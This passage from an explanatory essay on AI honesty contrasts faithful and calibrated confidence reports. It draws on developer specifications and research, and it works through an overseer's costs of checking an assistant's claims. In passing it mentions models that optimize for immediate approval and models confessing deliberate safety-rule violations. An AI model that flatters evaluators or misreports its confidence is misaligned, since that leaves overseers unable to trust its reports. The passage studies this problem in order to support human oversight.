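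The paper says its design helps with eliciting latent knowledge because the system has to give its reasons as statements, each with a probability, and these have to be consistent with one another. It concedes that the problem is "not fully resolved", since a model could contain beliefs that it can't express in words.

Friedl and colleagues briefly remark that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI, although such systems are not meant to be agents. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.) The fit isn't perfect, because no evaluator marks the Predictor's answers about hidden facts. But a similar ambiguity could arise if a Predictor came to treat "x is true" as "x is what careful people would accept", since the two readings would agree on every verified fact in the dataset.

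Bengio and colleagues could reply that the literal reading explains the records better. One fact about the bridge can account for the claims in many sources at once, while a separate theory of what people accept has to be more complicated. If so, training would favor the literal reading, and the condition of the impossibility theorem would not hold. This is plausible for dates and measurements, but less so for subjects where nearly all the evidence consists of what people have said.

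### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, the company reorganized it around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which means "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

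That phrase mixes two standards. Reporting what the model is uncertain about suggests faithfulness, since the report is correct if it matches the model's own uncertainty. "Knows" implies truth, since nobody can know that a bridge opened in 1931 if it opened in 1932. Other values in the same summary add standards. Care includes doing work that people can rely on, so the claims they rely on must be true. Supporting human agency includes strengthening people's ability to understand, which depends on what the reader takes from a reply.

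Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. He quotes a warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where its abilities are most needed. This in effect rejects the evaluator's verdict as a goal. The impossibility result raises the question of whether training on people's ratings can avoid making that verdict the goal.

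Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should act, Claude should be calibrated and open about its own confidence. Calibration usually means that stated confidence matches the truth, while openness requires faithfulness, a match with the model's own confidence. A model can satisfy both for most claims. But if it repeats a misprint 98 times in 100, it would have to say "98%" to be open and give a much lower number to be calibrated.

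An overseer can't test these descriptions of good conduct as they stand. She would need to know which event the stated confidence refers to and which cases the developer used to count how often it happens. Still, it would be unreasonable to expect a statistical definition in each line.

### Truth first or faithfulness first

Yona and colleagues argue for faithful uncertainty and see it as a help to oversight. As AI output becomes harder for users to verify, they say, honest doubt becomes a safety requirement because it prompts people to check a claim or look for another source. An agent that can search the web also has to judge when its own knowledge is good enough and how far to trust a page that contradicts it. Without a sense of its own uncertainty, it will look up things it already knows and fail to look up things it doesn't.

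Yona and colleagues also doubt that better probes will find a signal inside models that separates true claims from false ones, as some researchers expect. Such a signal would have to exist for the whole range of obscure facts, they argue, and existing probes generalize poorly. Training models to confess, they add, has worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but not for hallucinations, and a model can't report an error it has no internal signal for.

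A worked example shows how much each standard is worth to the overseer. Suppose she receives 1,000 claims of three kinds.

| Kind of claim | Number | Repeated answers that agree | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented facts | 700 | 98% | 98% |
| Local history | 200 | 98% | 90% |
| Obscure statistics | 100 | 60% | 60% |

With a check at 1 unit and a missed error at 20, her costs depend on which claims she checks.

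| Rule | Checks | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 74 | 1,480 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Check if agreement is below 95% | 100 | 34 | 780 |
| Check if less than 95% of that kind of claim is true | 300 | 14 | 580 |

A faithful assistant saves her 220 units compared with checking everything, and measuring its faithfulness doesn't require an answer key, which is a reason to start with faithfulness. The remaining saving of 200 comes from knowing that claims about local history are less reliable than they seem. She wouldn't learn this from a broad truth standard, because 96% of the 900 consistent claims are true overall. An assistant calibrated on all of them together would say 96%, and she would still leave the local history unchecked.

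To find the weak spot, she has to check some claims that look safe. If she checks 100 of the local history claims at random, she should find about ten errors, rather than the two expected from the assistant's numbers. This uses 100 units once, and she recovers them within the first 1,000 claims. The sample has to be random because disputed claims are a biased selection.

Yona and colleagues regard better knowledge and faithful uncertainty as complementary, so the disagreement is about what the stated number should mean when the two standards conflict. For the overseer in this example, the number should be 90% for local history. An assistant that says 98% there is faithful, but it leads her to skip checks worth doing.

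Faithfulness offers less protection than the word suggests when she can't check claims at all, though its case might seem strongest there because no one can measure truth. In the example of the weather reporter with the jammed gauge, an evaluation simulator that says "no wind" in 98 of 100 replies, and is "98% sure" each time, is perfectly faithful by the usual measure. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the AI's best guess, and answer agreement can't show whether it is.

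The measure can alert an overseer to a possible problem even when the overseer doesn't know the truth. If an assistant says it is 97% sure of a claim but contradicts it in 40 of 100 further replies, that suggests something is wrong with the number or the answer. The mismatch can also have an innocent explanation, such as a reply in which the assistant found a way to verify its result. It is therefore a reason to look more closely at the claim, but not proof that the confidence is too high.

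An overseer who wants to know how often the AI is right on hard claims depends on the few that someone can eventually settle. Friedl and colleagues note that a hidden fact can become observable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope about one degree from there. An overseer can settle a few hard claims by paying for an unusually thorough review of some programs or by waiting for some forecasts to resolve. The results show how often the settled claims that the AI gave 95% confidence were true. They are better evidence about hard claims than the AI's record on easy ones, although the claims that can be settled may still be easier than the rest.

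This is a reason to give her separate figures instead of one number for every purpose. For the bridge, the assistant or the software around it could report that the assistant gives 1931 in 98% of its replies, and that 90% of its checked claims about local history have been true. The 90% is her reason to visit the archive. If nobody had checked claims of that kind, there would be no such accuracy figure, and the assistant should say so instead of substituting the 98%.
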